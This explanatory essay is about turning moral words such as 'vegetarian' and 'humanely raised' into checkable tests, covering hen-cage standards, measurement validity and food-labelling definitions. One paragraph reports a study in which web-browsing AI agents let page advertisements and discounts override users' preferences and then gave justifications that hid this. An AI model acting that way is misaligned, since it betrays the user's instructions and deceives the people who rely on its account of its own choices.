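# Operationalising Moral Values for Machines: How Words like "Vegetarian" and "Humanely Raised" Get Checkable Definitions

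## What a machine needs before it can act on a moral word

Operationalising a value means turning it into a test that a person or a machine can run on the information available. People use "vegetarian", "humane" and "fair" every day without such a test, and they mostly get by because a listener can guess what the speaker meant or ask. A search for vegetarian restaurants, however, must either list a steakhouse or leave it out, and some rule determines which, even if nobody thought about the rule. Social scientists face the same general problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), a paper on fairness in computer systems, gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers can't observe directly and so infer from data they can collect. Moral words add another difficulty, because two people who disagree about the test for "vegetarian" may actually disagree about what they owe to animals.

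Michael Klenk (2019), a philosopher writing for the website 3 Quarks Daily, gives the example of a moral-advice device that asks a vegetarian to specify what she means by "vegetarianism". She might mean eating meat-free meals, which any restaurant that offers them could provide (the menu reading), or eating only at meat-free restaurants (the kitchen reading). More strictly, she might mean that no animal was harmed in producing the food (the production reading). A vegetarian could sensibly want any of these. Here is what happens when an app applies each reading to four invented restaurants.

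| Restaurant | Menu reading | Kitchen reading | Production reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse with one meatless dish | passes | fails | fails |
| Meat-free restaurant that serves eggs | passes | passes | fails |
| Vegan café | passes | passes | uncertain |
| Burger bar with no meatless dish | fails | fails | fails |

Three restaurants pass under the menu reading, two under the kitchen reading, and at most one under the production reading. Only the burger bar gets the same verdict under all three. The meat-free restaurant fails the production reading because it serves eggs. Hatcheries in most countries kill the male chicks of laying breeds, and farmers slaughter hens once they lay fewer eggs.

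Whether a vegan café meets the standard "no animal harmed" depends on which deaths count. Ploughing, harvesting and pest control kill mice and insects, so if the phrase covers every death involved in producing the food, probably no kitchen passes. If it covers only animals farmed or caught for food, the café has a good chance. Even then, the app's answer would be only as reliable as its data. The OpenStreetMap Wiki, the handbook of a world map that volunteers edit, lets mappers mark a place as vegan-only when "all or practically all" of its products are vegan, so a café with that label might still sell honey.

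### The parts of a test

The *value* is what the person considers worth protecting, in this case the welfare of animals. A *criterion* is a condition that a thing must meet for the word to apply, such as "the restaurant serves at least one full meal without meat or fish". Software cannot look into the kitchen, so it also needs an *indicator*, which is observable evidence that the restaurant meets the criterion. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a work on testing language software, uses temperature as an example. The readings of two thermometers are indicators of the average kinetic energy of molecules, each with its own error.

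The menu is the obvious indicator for a restaurant, but menus can be misleading too. On the OpenStreetMap Wiki discussion page *Talk:Key:diet:*, one contributor mentions fish-and-chip shops in North Yorkshire that fry their chips in beef dripping. A program that finds "chips" on the menu and classifies them as vegetarian because potatoes are plants would send a vegetarian there.

A machine also needs a *threshold*, the point on a scale at which the answer changes from no to yes. The map's volunteers have argued for years about one for Klenk's menu reading, which sounds as if it needs none. In *Proposal:Vegetarian*, TomChance (2011) found the existing label for vegetarian cuisine unsatisfactory and asked for a way to record whether a place offers vegetarian options or sells only vegetarian food. This is the same ambiguity between the menu reading and the kitchen reading that Klenk wrote about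 much later. The proposal did not settle how much vegetarian food a place must offer to count as having options.

The map's written rules now give more than one answer. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:diet:* reserves "yes" for places with a proper choice that is constantly available, which in a restaurant means a full meal. A restaurant whose only vegetarian dishes are starters gets a "no", as does a pub that can offer a vegetarian only a baked potato or a green salad. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:diet:vegetarian* refers readers to that page for details but defines "yes" as a decent amount of vegetarian products, "limited" as very few and "no" as none, which would make the same pub "limited". The invented steakhouse, with its single meatless dish, gets a "yes" under the general rule as long as the dish makes a full meal and stays on the menu, but looks more like "limited" under the rule for the vegetarian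 tag.

Contributors have tried to repair this, mostly by proposing further criteria. They disagree about which restaurants should qualify, not about what meat is. On OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Talk:Key:diet:vegan*, one contributor asks in 2021 whether "yes" can be right for a steakhouse with twenty meat mains and perhaps two vegetarian ones. Another objects in 2024 that almost every place would count as "limited", since a hot-dog stand can always serve the bun and mustard without the sausage. In April 2026 a vegan's parent asks for at least two vegan options, clearly visible on the menu. An earlier wording of the general rule asked for "explicit efforts" by restaurants. A mapper complained in 2016 that, read literally, this excluded Indian and Lebanese restaurants, which serve vegetarian food without making any special effort.

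The last term is *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for a concept nobody can measure directly. *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024) borrows the methodologist Rigdon's description of a proxy as an "empirical stand-in" for such a concept. A proxy should therefore be judged by whether it resembles the concept closely enough. "Humanely raised" needs proxies, while "vegetarian" can mostly do without them.

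### The artificial moral advisor

Klenk's essay is about a larger proposal, the artificial moral advisor, which is software that advises a person on moral choices using criteria the person supplies. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), by the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu, gives the fullest early description. They start by observing that people often fall short of their own standards for ordinary reasons. Someone who cares about animals has no time to research eggs at the supermarket and picks the box with the green field on it. Someone who wants to recycle a cup does not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin will go.

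Their remedy has four steps, which they take from apps that find cheap restaurants nearby. The software takes in information from the environment, models it according to its criteria, performs the task it has instructions for, and returns an output. They argue that these operations stay the same when a moral criterion replaces "cheap". In the egg case, the user tells the software that she cares about animal welfare, and it shows her which eggs to buy.

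Giubilini and Savulescu model their proposed software advisor on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake and no passions, and judges consistently. Unlike Firth's observer, whose judgments are absolute, the advisor gives conditional advice, such as "if these are your principles, then you ought to go to that restaurant". People therefore still do much of the work. The user supplies the principles, or answers questions from which the software works them out. A pool of moral experts sets basic filters so that the software will not advise anyone on killing or stealing, and experts might also prepare ready-made versions, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. The user then decides whether to take the advice.

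To get from "if these are your principles" to "that restaurant", software needs a rule that links the principles to something it can check. Suppose a user tells the egg software only that she cares about animals, and it treats "free-range" on the box as its criterion for welfare. According to *More Humane Food Shopping FAQ*, a shoppers' guide from the animal charity ASPCA, free-range hens in the United States have some access to the outdoors, but no regulation covers the size or quality of the space or how much time the hens get in it, and they may spend most of their lives inside. The software could therefore do all four steps correctly and still recommend eggs from hens that were rarely outdoors, because the user never gave it a rule for judging welfare from what is on the box.

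The restaurant example in the same paper shows this gap. A person concerned for animal wellbeing might look for a place that serves "(only) vegetarian food", or for one whose meat all comes from non-intensive farms. Without the bracketed "only", a steakhouse with a vegetarian dish would qualify; with it, only a meat-free restaurant would. The farming criterion would also admit a grill that buys all its meat from such farms. The paper presents these as different things the same person might want, and the software cannot search until somebody has picked one. The paper also says the advisor will be consistent, giving the same output for the same criteria and facts, but an app built on any of the three readings would meet that standard.

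*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built on a language model and writes the missing step as a separate function, ψ(q, v) = p. Given a situation q and an abstract value v, such as loyalty, the function returns a precept p that states what the value requires in that situation. The function is partial, so it returns nothing for some pairs of situation and value. The assistant then checks the likely consequences of each possible action against the precepts in a separate reasoning step. In this design the language model computes ψ, so the model would supply the definition of "vegetarian" for tonight's dinner.

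### Why choosing the test is a moral decision

Klenk's central claim is that operationalising a value is itself a moral decision, and the four restaurants support this. Two vegetarians with complete information about all four, down to each recipe and supplier, can still disagree about the steakhouse, because one thinks her duty is to avoid eating meat and the other thinks she should not give money to a business that sells it. A programmer who builds the app on the menu reading sides with the first vegetarian, even if he thinks the choice is purely technical.

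Some people hold the strict view on principle. In an opinion piece for the Hong Kong Free Press, Stevie Go (2017) argues that a vegetarian restaurant should never stock or offer anything it has not verified as vegetarian, and that it should be a haven where people consume nothing else. Go uses "vegetarian-friendly" for a place that merely includes vegetarian dishes. On this view, an app that tags the steakhouse "vegetarian" is mistaken and makes the word less useful to the people who need it.

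The app could treat this as a question about meaning and ask the user what she has in mind. That is sensible, though Klenk has objections to definitions that users write for themselves, as well as to those that designers preset. But asking only shifts the decision to the user, and if she has never thought about whether she minds the steakhouse, she has to work out what she believes before she can answer.

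The claim is less convincing for some of the smaller choices. Whether "yes" requires one vegan dish or two mostly affects whether someone gets a decent dinner, and the mappers could settle it by vote without anyone's conscience being at stake. A minimum floor space for hens is also a number on a scale, but it matters more because it determines how the birds live.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about their own, non-moral measures. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that AI has made operationalisations so easy to generate that a researcher who picks one is often choosing among different concepts, not just among ways of measuring the same one. AI can draft the scoring rules and work out what each would imply, but it cannot determine which of them answers the research question. The three readings of "vegetarian" are likewise different concepts. A language model could write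 fifty definitions of "vegetarian restaurant" in a minute and count how many places in town pass each, but someone would still have to choose which definition to use.

A machine that is given no value to follow still acts on some default. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four AI agents that browse the web for a user, on copies of sites such as Amazon and Yelp. Across 14 tasks, some instructions carried a broad value such as universalism, some a concrete preference such as "choose vegan options", and some neither. Values and preferences both moved the agents' choices in the expected direction. Without either, the agents took the shortest path to finishing and leaned towards frugality and conformity. Discounts and advertisements on the page often overrode what the user had asked for, and the agents then produced justifications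 that hid this. Because the sites were copies and the tasks were fixed, the frequencies may not carry over to live shopping. The researchers also picked values they could tie to observable actions on a web page, and they had to operationalise "universalism" themselves before they could test whether an agent respected it.

### An ingredient list and a life

"Vegetarian" is a fairly easy moral word on the menu and kitchen readings, because they concern ingredients. The rules for borderline ingredients can get intricate, but a cook can list what is in the dish and a laboratory could check the list. "Humanely raised" is harder because it concerns how an animal was treated while it was alive, and two steaks from very different farms can look and taste the same. The production reading of "vegetarian" is hard to check for the same reason, since it depends on events that left no trace in the food.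 "Humane" also praises the treatment it describes, which makes it what philosophers call a thick concept and gives people one more thing to disagree about.

Commercial databases reflect the difference. Google's documentation for its place data, which other companies' apps can query, lists a field for whether a place serves vegetarian food but gives no threshold for it. Google also has separate place types for vegetarian and vegan restaurants, so a developer can use the field for the menu reading and the place types for something close to the kitchen reading. The data has fields for cocktails, dogs and live music, but none for how farmers raised the animals.

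Someone who wants that information has to find a proxy, and there are many to choose from. Giubilini and Savulescu name the Humane Eating Project, a phone app from a San Diego charity, as an existing example of what they propose. In March 2014, before the app came out, Food Tank's *Humanely Sourced Meals at the Tip of Your Fingers* reported that it would show whether a restaurant buys from a farm that an outside body has certified as humane. At launch, VentureBeat's *This mobile app displays cruelty-free food options near you* described a database of over 16,000 American restaurants that had vegan or vegetarian menus or explicitly stated that their meat was humanely raised. "Humanely raised" meant that the animal had a nutritious diet without antibiotics or hormones, enough space, shelter and resting areas, and the chance to behave naturally.

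The list of criteria is quite detailed, but on this account the evidence that a restaurant met them was the restaurant's own word. A restaurant with an honest supplier and no certificate would pass if its statement were enough and fail if certification were required. A restaurant that lies would also pass on its statement. ASPCA's *Moving Toward More Humane Restaurants* cites a Tampa Bay Times investigation that found virtually no regulation of what American menus claim about how animals were raised, so some restaurants could promote one thing and serve another. Giubilini and Savulescu describe human emotions as imperfect proxies for careful reasoning and say that the advisor would supply "the real thing", but here the advisor would itself be relying on a proxy, such as a statement or a certificate, for how the animals were raised.

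Diners cannot tell from a plate of kosher food which rules the kitchen followed, and Jewish denominations observe different rules. In 2011, a contributor to the OpenStreetMap Wiki proposed that the map record the certifying authority's name next to the word "kosher", because most patrons decide based on whether they recognise the certifier. The contributor added that the same format could be used for other kinds of certification.

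## The steps from a value to a checkable requirement

Before a certifier can inspect a kitchen or a farm, somebody has to write down what the inspector should look for. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, Ibo van de Poel (2013), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, describes how engineers and regulators turn values into such instructions. He arranges the steps in a three-layer "values hierarchy". The top layer contains values, such as animal welfare. The middle layer contains norms, which are general prescriptions such as "hens should have enough living space". The bottom layer contains design requirements, such as a minimum floor area per hen, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A design requirement is a criterion with its indicator and threshold already specified.

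*Specification* connects each layer to the one below it by adding content to a general value or norm so that it settles particular cases in one context. In the other direction, each lower layer is *for the sake of* the one above. Farmers provide floor area for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of the hens' welfare. This relation runs only one way, since it makes no sense to say that we value hens' welfare for the sake of giving them floor space. If we keep asking "why?", we eventually reach something that people value for its own sake. Something can serve a value in several ways. A nest box is a means to letting a hen lay undisturbed, while a rule against sharp edges on perches only removes something that could hurt her.

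### The hen cage

Van de Poel's main example is housing for laying hens. The engineers who designed battery cages cared mostly about economic efficiency, which they could measure with numbers such as eggs per hen, weight of feed per weight of eggs, and mortality. They had no comparable measures for welfare. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in their natural environment, helped to supply them. If a caged hen behaved abnormally, or never did something that hens normally do, ethologists took this as a sign that she might be failing to adapt.

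This work produced four norms: hens should have enough living space, nests to lay in, litter for scratching and dustbathing, and perches to rest on. The Brambell Committee, which the British government set up in the 1960s, had already roughly defined "enough" space as room for an animal to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs without difficulty.

Governments then turned the norms into numerical requirements. Van de Poel gives the European figures for the 1980s and for the 1999 directive, which ended bare battery cages by 2012. *The barren battery cage*, a page from the campaign group Compassion in Food Business, gives the later minimum for bare cages.

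| Housing | Minimum area per hen | Norms with a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Battery cage, rules of the 1980s | 450 cm² | space |
| Battery cage, later minimum | 550 cm² | space |
| Enriched cage, 1999 directive | 750 cm², of which 600 cm² usable | space, nest, litter, perch |
| Aviary (open housing on several levels), 1999 directive | about 1,100 cm² usable | space, nest, litter, perch |

A sheet of A4 paper is about 620 cm², so the first two figures are both smaller than a page. The difference between 750 and 600 cm² depends on what counts as floor. Humane Society International's *Welfare Issues with Furnished Cages* (2024) describes the 600 cm² as additional to the space inside the nest box, so an advertiser and a critic could correctly quote different figures for the same cage.

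The requirements in the table changed because regulators changed how much they were willing to demand of farmers. Every row is still there for the sake of animal welfare, and hens did not get bigger. According to van de Poel, the rules of the 1980s left out nests, litter and perches because requiring them would in effect have banned the standard cage, which seemed economically undesirable. The figure of 450 was probably a similar compromise. If so, the price of eggs had already influenced a number that the hierarchy lists under animal welfare, and nobody could tell this from the number.

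### Why the number does not follow from the value

Van de Poel insists that the downward steps are not deductions, in which anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Someone who accepts that hens need enough living space, and knows every fact about how hens move, still has to decide what a hen should be able to do in the space before she can arrive at 450 or 750 cm². Compassion in World Farming's *Position note on enriched cages* (2024), another campaign document, lists the area a hen uses for different activities. Standing takes 670 cm² on average, dustbathing 1,190 and turning round 1,316. The note gives two figures for wing flapping, 1,693 and 2,841. A regulator can use these measurements to work out what each minimum would allow, but they don't settle which of these activities a hen is owed, or whether all the hens should be able to do them at once.

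The requirements also depend on the housing system. The 1999 directive set separate requirements for three types of housing, so the same norm for the same species led to different numbers in one law. Other values also affect the requirements. In van de Poel's hierarchy for aviaries, animal welfare requires at least 250 cm² of littered area per hen, while environmental sustainability requires less litter, to limit ammonia emissions.

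The steps from a value to a requirement are not deductions, so a good reason for holding the value does not automatically justify the requirement. Even if everyone agrees that animal welfare matters, a farmer whose cages meet the 450 cm² rule can't defend them by citing that agreement. How much the value supports the rule depends on how well the rule specifies the value.

Van de Poel proposes two conditions for turning a value into norms. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be a sufficient response. "Enough living space" meets the first condition, because anyone who cares about a hen's welfare has a reason to give her room.

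The figure of 450 cm² does much worse as an appropriate version of that norm. Five hens kept at this minimum share 2,250 cm². A hen turning round uses 1,316 cm², which leaves about 230 cm² for each of the others, although a standing hen takes up 670 cm². She can turn only by shoving the others, so she cannot turn "without difficulty". The areas for turning and standing are averages that a campaign group chose to quote, but the five hens would fit only if those averages were nearly double the true values.

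The rules of the 1980s fail the second condition because they covered only one of the four norms. The 1999 directive covered all four, but people still disagree about whether that is enough. FAWC's *Opinion on enriched cages for laying hens*, from the British government's advisers on farm animal welfare, lists the remaining concerns as continuous confinement, restrictions on movement and some behaviours, and a lack of meaningful enrichment. FAWC also notes that some observers prefer the name "furnished cage", because it is a matter of opinion whether the fittings enrich the cage from the hen's point of view. "Enriched" is a thick concept, like "humane", and the directive applies it to any cage that meets its list of requirements.

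### Deciding what welfare means

The four norms all depend on the ethologists' earlier choice to treat welfare as the fulfilment of needs that hens have in natural circumstances. Van de Poel calls this step *conceptualisation*, or saying what a value means in general, before any particular use. Specification adds the details of one context, so it requires knowledge of cages, while conceptualisation requires little. He mentions that philosophers might ask why natural circumstances should be the standard, and that one could instead conceptualise welfare as how the animals feel, perhaps measured through stress. An inspector using that conceptualisation would spend more time examining hens and less measuring cages.

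*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a Delft Design for Values Institute blog post about one of his lectures, criticises the three-layer diagram for leaving out this step and proposes a fourth layer for it. The criticism seems right. The post quotes an example from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum about privacy in hospital records. Designers might take privacy to mean that only authorised staff can open particular fields of a record. A critic who takes it to mean control over information about oneself would give access only to the patient by default. Neither side has made a mistake in specification, and specifying staff access in more detail would not resolve their disagreement.

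In the same lecture, van de Poel suggested using the hierarchy to find out where people disagree. The two vegetarians who disagree about the steakhouse differ over a norm, while the mappers who argue over whether to require one vegan dish or two mostly differ over a requirement. A listener asked whether someone who cares about animals should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that this was an important moral question but said that his approach does not cover it. A regulator could therefore follow every step carefully and never consider whether to allow cages.

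### What floor area measures

Social scientists have a similar account of how to turn an idea into a number. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier argued that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether measurements reflected the concepts they were supposed to measure. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (2024) summarises their scheme as four levels and attributes problems to mismatches between them. *Measurement and Fairness*, by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, applied this kind of measurement theory to fairness in computer systems, and *Position*, by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), adapted the four levels to generative AI.

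The first level is the *background concept*, everything that people associate with a word such as "welfare". The second is the *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that connects the word to observable things. The third is the *instrument*, the procedure for getting a measurement, and the fourth is the *measurement*, or score. For hens, the systematised concept might be the fulfilment of the four needs. The instrument for one of them might be "divide the usable floor area by the number of hens", and the score might be 612 cm² per hen. A design requirement sets a threshold for that score.

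Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They choose the groups and a definition, then list linguistic patterns that demean people, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Human annotators count the patterns in a system's output, and the total is the score. If the list leaves out common slurs, the fault is in the systematised concept, and more careful counting would not fix it. Wallach and colleagues want people outside engineering to help debate the systematised concept before its choices become hard to see in code. These people often get no chance to do so because machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument, as Wallach, Desai and Pangakis observed in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024).

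*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for it, which can be applied to floor area. *Face validity* requires only that the measure look reasonable. Floor area meets this requirement, since a badly crowded hen is plainly not doing well. *Content validity* requires the measure to cover the parts of the concept that matter, and floor area covers just one of the four needs.

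Area per hen is an average, so it does not fully measure how much room a hen has to move. Humane Society International reports that small furnished cages hold 10 to 12 birds and the largest hold 60. At 600 cm² each, ten hens share 6,000 cm² and sixty share 36,000 cm². A hen has a better chance of finding room to flap her wings in the larger cage, although the area per hen is the same.

Some of the evidence that floor area measures welfare has to come from comparing it with other variables. Floor area has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of welfare, such as injuries, and *discriminant validity* if it does not simply track something else. Hens in aviaries have more floor area than hens in cages, but they also live in a different kind of building, and their farmer probably gets a better price for the eggs. If the aviary hens are healthier, a researcher can't attribute this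 to floor area until she has compared flocks with different amounts of it in the same kind of housing.

*Predictive validity* is whether the score predicts what it should, such as how many hens will have broken bones at the end of the laying period. *Hypothesis validity* is whether the measure changes as we would expect from what we already believe about the concept. Ethologists think that hens need nests, so welfare should fall if a farmer removes them, but the area per hen would stay the same or even increase. *Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the measure, including farmers designing housing to meet the number.

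A small floor area per hen is fairly good evidence that hens are badly off, because it physically prevents them from doing some things, but a large one is much weaker evidence that they are well. A regulator might still choose floor area as the requirement, since two inspectors with tape measures will agree about it but may disagree about a hen's mood.

### Is there anything beyond the test?

All of these checks assume that welfare is something more than floor area. The physicist Percy Bridgman rejected the same kind of assumption in physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he held that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it. On this view, called operationalism, length is simply what we get by laying a ruler end to end along an object. Bridgman had a good motive, since Einstein had shown that physicists had talked for centuries about distant events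 happening at the same time without saying how anyone would check.

The standard objection is that two tests would then define two concepts. Surveyors who measure long distances with light would be measuring something other than length. Bridgman accepted this and said that strictly the two should have different names. Most people find that unacceptable. A mercury thermometer and a digital one would measure different things, and their agreement would be a coincidence. We normally treat that agreement as evidence that both work.

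The objection is stronger for moral words. People criticised the rule of 450 cm² of floor per hen as too weak, and their criticism made sense. If "welfare" had meant only that much floor, every hen that had it would have had welfare by definition, and nobody could have coherently called the rule too weak. The 1999 directive would also have changed the word's meaning instead of raising the standard.

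Bridgman's caution is still useful to anyone combining two databases that both use the label "vegetarian". Keeping the two labels separate is safer until someone has checked how much they overlap.

### A hierarchy that software can read

A program that contains only the test can't compare the test with the value behind it. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes storing the upper layers as well, in a value taxonomy, a network of nodes joined by arrows that run from general to specific. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are properties, statements that software can verify automatically. A node can have more than one parent, so "equal treatment" can come under both "equality" and "social justice". Properties appear only at the ends of branches because, as *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno,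 2024) explains, it would be odd for something so concrete to be the more general idea.

Each node can also have an importance, which in the examples runs from −1 (the person or group opposes it) to 1. A parent's importance must be an average of its children's, so a value cannot be very important if everything under it is trivial.

The running example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they did not want members who only asked for help. A second community supported older people, who mostly ask for help and don't volunteer. There, fairness came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy keeps both branches under "fairness", and each community decides how important each property is. The second community gives the give-and-take properties an importance of 0 and the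 even-division property 0.9.

To compute how well a community's behaviour aligns with its values, the software takes each property *p*, multiplies its importance *I(p)* by the degree *s(p)* to which the behaviour satisfies it, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties *n*:

A = (Σ I(p) × s(p)) / n

In the worked example, give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while even division has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. This is more than half the maximum score, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, and a community that satisfied both perfectly would score 0.75.

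The hen requirements fit the same format. If each of the four norms has one property under it, each with an importance of 1, a battery cage that fully meets the space requirement but has no nest, litter or perch scores 0.25. Deleting the other three branches raises its score to 1. The score measures how well the cage does on the branches someone included, while van de Poel's second condition, sufficiency, concerns the ones they left out.

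Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the abstract concepts and engineers to define the properties. Their own example suggests that this division of labour is risky. One possible property compares how often a member asks for help with how often others choose her to help. They imagine that some members volunteer repeatedly, are never chosen, and then find that the app won't let them ask for anything. A second property fixes this by counting offers. But an engineer who chooses between these properties is deciding whether an unused offer earns help in return, which is a question about what members owe one another.

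The formula for this second property also contains an error. According to the description, members should not ask for more help than they offer. But the formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and the satisfaction score rises with that ratio, so a member who asked for ten favours and offered one would score very well. Software would apply the formula as written, but a reader can see that it is backwards because the node above it still reads "balanced give and take". If Bridgman were right that the concept is only the operation, the formula would define balance and could not be wrong about it.

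## What counts as vegetarian: written definitions and borderline foods

An app that lists restaurants with vegetarian options needs a definition of a vegetarian dish, and several organisations have tried to write one. The best-known attempt is ISO 23662, *Definitions and technical criteria for foods and food ingredients suitable for vegetarians* (2021), a six-page standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Companies follow it voluntarily, mostly in dealings with one another. For example, a biscuit factory that orders a vegetarian flavouring needs its supplier to mean the same thing by "vegetarian". In January 2024 Europe's standards body adopted the text unchanged, which obliged national standards bodies to withdraw conflicting standards but did not make it law.

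A few years earlier, in April 2016, the consumer ministers of Germany's federal states had unanimously backed a shorter text, Verbraucherschutzministerkonferenz's *Definitionen vegan-vegetarisch*. State officials, the food industry and a vegetarian association had drafted the half-page document together, according to the European Vegetarian Union (2021). The ministers' conference can't pass laws. It agrees "joint political positions", as a lobbyist explained in FoodNavigator's *Germany backs proposal for legal definition of vegetarian and vegan food*. Even so, the ministers made the definition the standard for food inspections, according to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament.

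### Which animals, and which of their products

ISO defines an animal as "any being belonging to the taxonomic classification Kingdom Animalia", which covers all vertebrates and all multicellular invertebrates. A biologist can apply this to an oyster, a sponge or a beetle without asking whether it feels pain. The definition excludes yeasts, bacteria and mushrooms.

The basic rule is that a vegetarian food must not be a product of animal origin or be made with animal-derived ingredients or processing aids at any stage. A *processing aid* is a substance used during production but not meant to stay in the food. For example, some brewers add isinglass, which comes from the swim bladders of fish, to make the yeast in beer clump together and sink. The beer then doesn't count as vegetarian, even though hardly any isinglass reaches the glass.

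ISO then makes exceptions for three types of vegetarian. All three may have honey and other bee products, and products from the wool of living animals. Ovo-vegetarians may also have eggs from living animals, lacto-vegetarians may have milk, and ovo-lacto-vegetarians may have both. Wool is relevant to food because wool grease is a common source of the vitamin D3 that manufacturers add to breakfast cereal.

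The exceptions are presumably there because people can get these products without killing the animal. However, ISO does not apply that principle generally. Blood drawn from a living cow does not count as vegetarian because it is not on the list.

The German list looks almost the same, but a program that applied each text literally would sometimes classify the same food differently. ISO allows eggs from living animals, while the German ministers allow "Farmgeflügeleier", the eggs of farmed poultry. Caviar stripped from a living sturgeon therefore passes under ISO's wording but fails under the German wording, as does a wild gull's egg. An unlaid egg found inside a slaughtered hen fails under ISO's wording but seems to pass under the German. Royal jelly passes as one of ISO's "bee products", but the German list includes only honey, beeswax and propolis. I doubt these differences reflect any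 moral disagreement, since the drafters were probably all thinking of hens' eggs and honey.

India's rules differ on whether eggs count as vegetarian, which people there care about a great deal. The government requires a green dot on packaged vegetarian food and a brown symbol on all other packaged food, and it counts eggs as non-vegetarian. Food containing milk, honey, beeswax or shellac (a glaze from the secretions of lac insects) can still carry the green dot. Egg mayonnaise is therefore vegetarian in Germany but not in India, while a shellac-glazed sweet is vegetarian in India but not in Germany. The green dot is closest to ISO's lacto-vegetarian category, but its definition covers only what the food contains, so read literally it ignores processing aids that leave nothing behind. India's separate 2022 rules for vegan food exclude both milk and animal-derived processing aids.

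### Traces, shared machines and animal tests

Factories often make vegetarian and non-vegetarian products on the same line. ISO requires thorough cleaning "or comparable measures" before the vegetarian run, but sets no maximum for what may remain. The German definition tolerates unintended traces if they are technically unavoidable despite proper precautions. The Verbraucherschutzministerkonferenz's *Gründe und Ziele der Definitionen für die Begriffe vegan und vegetarisch* argues that zero tolerance would be an undue hardship for manufacturers, because usually only separate premises could keep traces out entirely.

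That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid supporting the use of animals, because a speck of milk powder left in a pipe creates no demand for milk, but it does not help someone with a milk allergy. BZfE's *Leitsätze für vegane und vegetarische Lebensmittel mit Ähnlichkeit zu Lebensmitteln tierischen Ursprungs* (2024), German guidelines for foods that imitate animal products, repeat the 2016 definition and warn that "vegan" does not mean "egg-free" or "milk-free".

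ISO also has a clause on animal testing, which the German definition lacks. Neither the manufacturer nor any company that works for it or that it controls may test the final product on animals. They may test an individual ingredient only when a public authority's procedures require it. The clause covers "tests of any kind", and ISO's definition of "animal" includes all vertebrates. A human reader would understand that this isn't meant to rule out tasting panels, but a program that applied the wording literally would reject any food the manufacturer had given to one, because human beings are vertebrates.

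### What happened before anyone collected the egg

ISO's criteria apply only after harvest or collection, and they exclude animal welfare, which ISO classes with fair trade as a socio-economic consideration. An egg therefore passes whether the hen lived in a field or in a wire cage with 450 cm² of space, and even if the hatchery killed the male chicks. Milk passes regardless of what happened to the calf. Carrots pass even if the farmer fertilised them with bone meal, and bread passes even if the combine harvester ran over mice.

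Combined with the clause on testing, this oddly means that a company loses the label if it tests its mayonnaise on rats, but keeps it no matter how badly its egg suppliers treat their hens.

There is a practical case for drawing the line here. A biscuit factory can ask its supplier what is in the egg powder, but it would struggle to trace how every hen lived, and many people who eat eggs use "vegetarian" as the name of a diet. But a person who is vegetarian for the sake of animals learns little from the label about how they were treated. ISO's standard is close to the kitchen reading of Klenk's example and does not cover the production reading.

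Other organisations also set rules for how ingredients are produced. Britain's Vegetarian Society has long required free-range eggs in products that carry its mark. According to Food Ingredients First's *Vegetarian Society registers certification marks in EU amid rising F&B demand*, the society has registered its marks in the EU, and its assessors check ingredients, processing aids and production controls, as well as the supply chain where something is unclear.

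The 2021 edition of the ISO standard is still current, but ISO could change its definition in a revision. A periodic review began on 15 January 2026. By late June ISO listed the review as closed but had not announced whether it would confirm, revise or withdraw the standard.

### A definition for people

The Vegan Society, whose founders coined the word "vegan" in Britain in 1944, defines veganism as a way of living that seeks to exclude all exploitation of animals and cruelty to them "as far as is possible and practicable". Someone whose only available medicine comes in a gelatine capsule can therefore take it and still be a vegan, although the capsule does not meet the German definition of vegan food, or presumably any other.

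Software can't apply that phrase to a product on its own. It would need data on whether the person is ill, what else the shop sells and what she can afford, as well as a threshold for how much trouble makes an alternative impracticable. Without the phrase, probably nobody would qualify, because wheat farming kills mice, but people may also use it to excuse whatever they find convenient. The society runs a separate trademark scheme for products, with fixed criteria, so it apparently also thinks that products need a different kind of test.

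### The missing European rule

Article 36(3)(b) of the EU's food information regulation, Regulation 1169/2011, requires the European Commission to adopt an implementing act on whether a food is suitable for vegetarians or vegans. The Commission does not appear to have done so yet. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that no EU rule defined "vegetarian" or "vegan", and its March 2025 presentation, *Food labelling in the EU*, still lists the subject under "no progress".

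In a joint call reported by FoodDrinkEurope (2021), the food industry's own association, manufacturers, retailers and consumer groups all asked for a binding definition, so resistance from companies does not explain the lack of one. For now, shoppers choose among private labels, some much stricter than others; BZfE singles out the requirements of the campaign group PETA.

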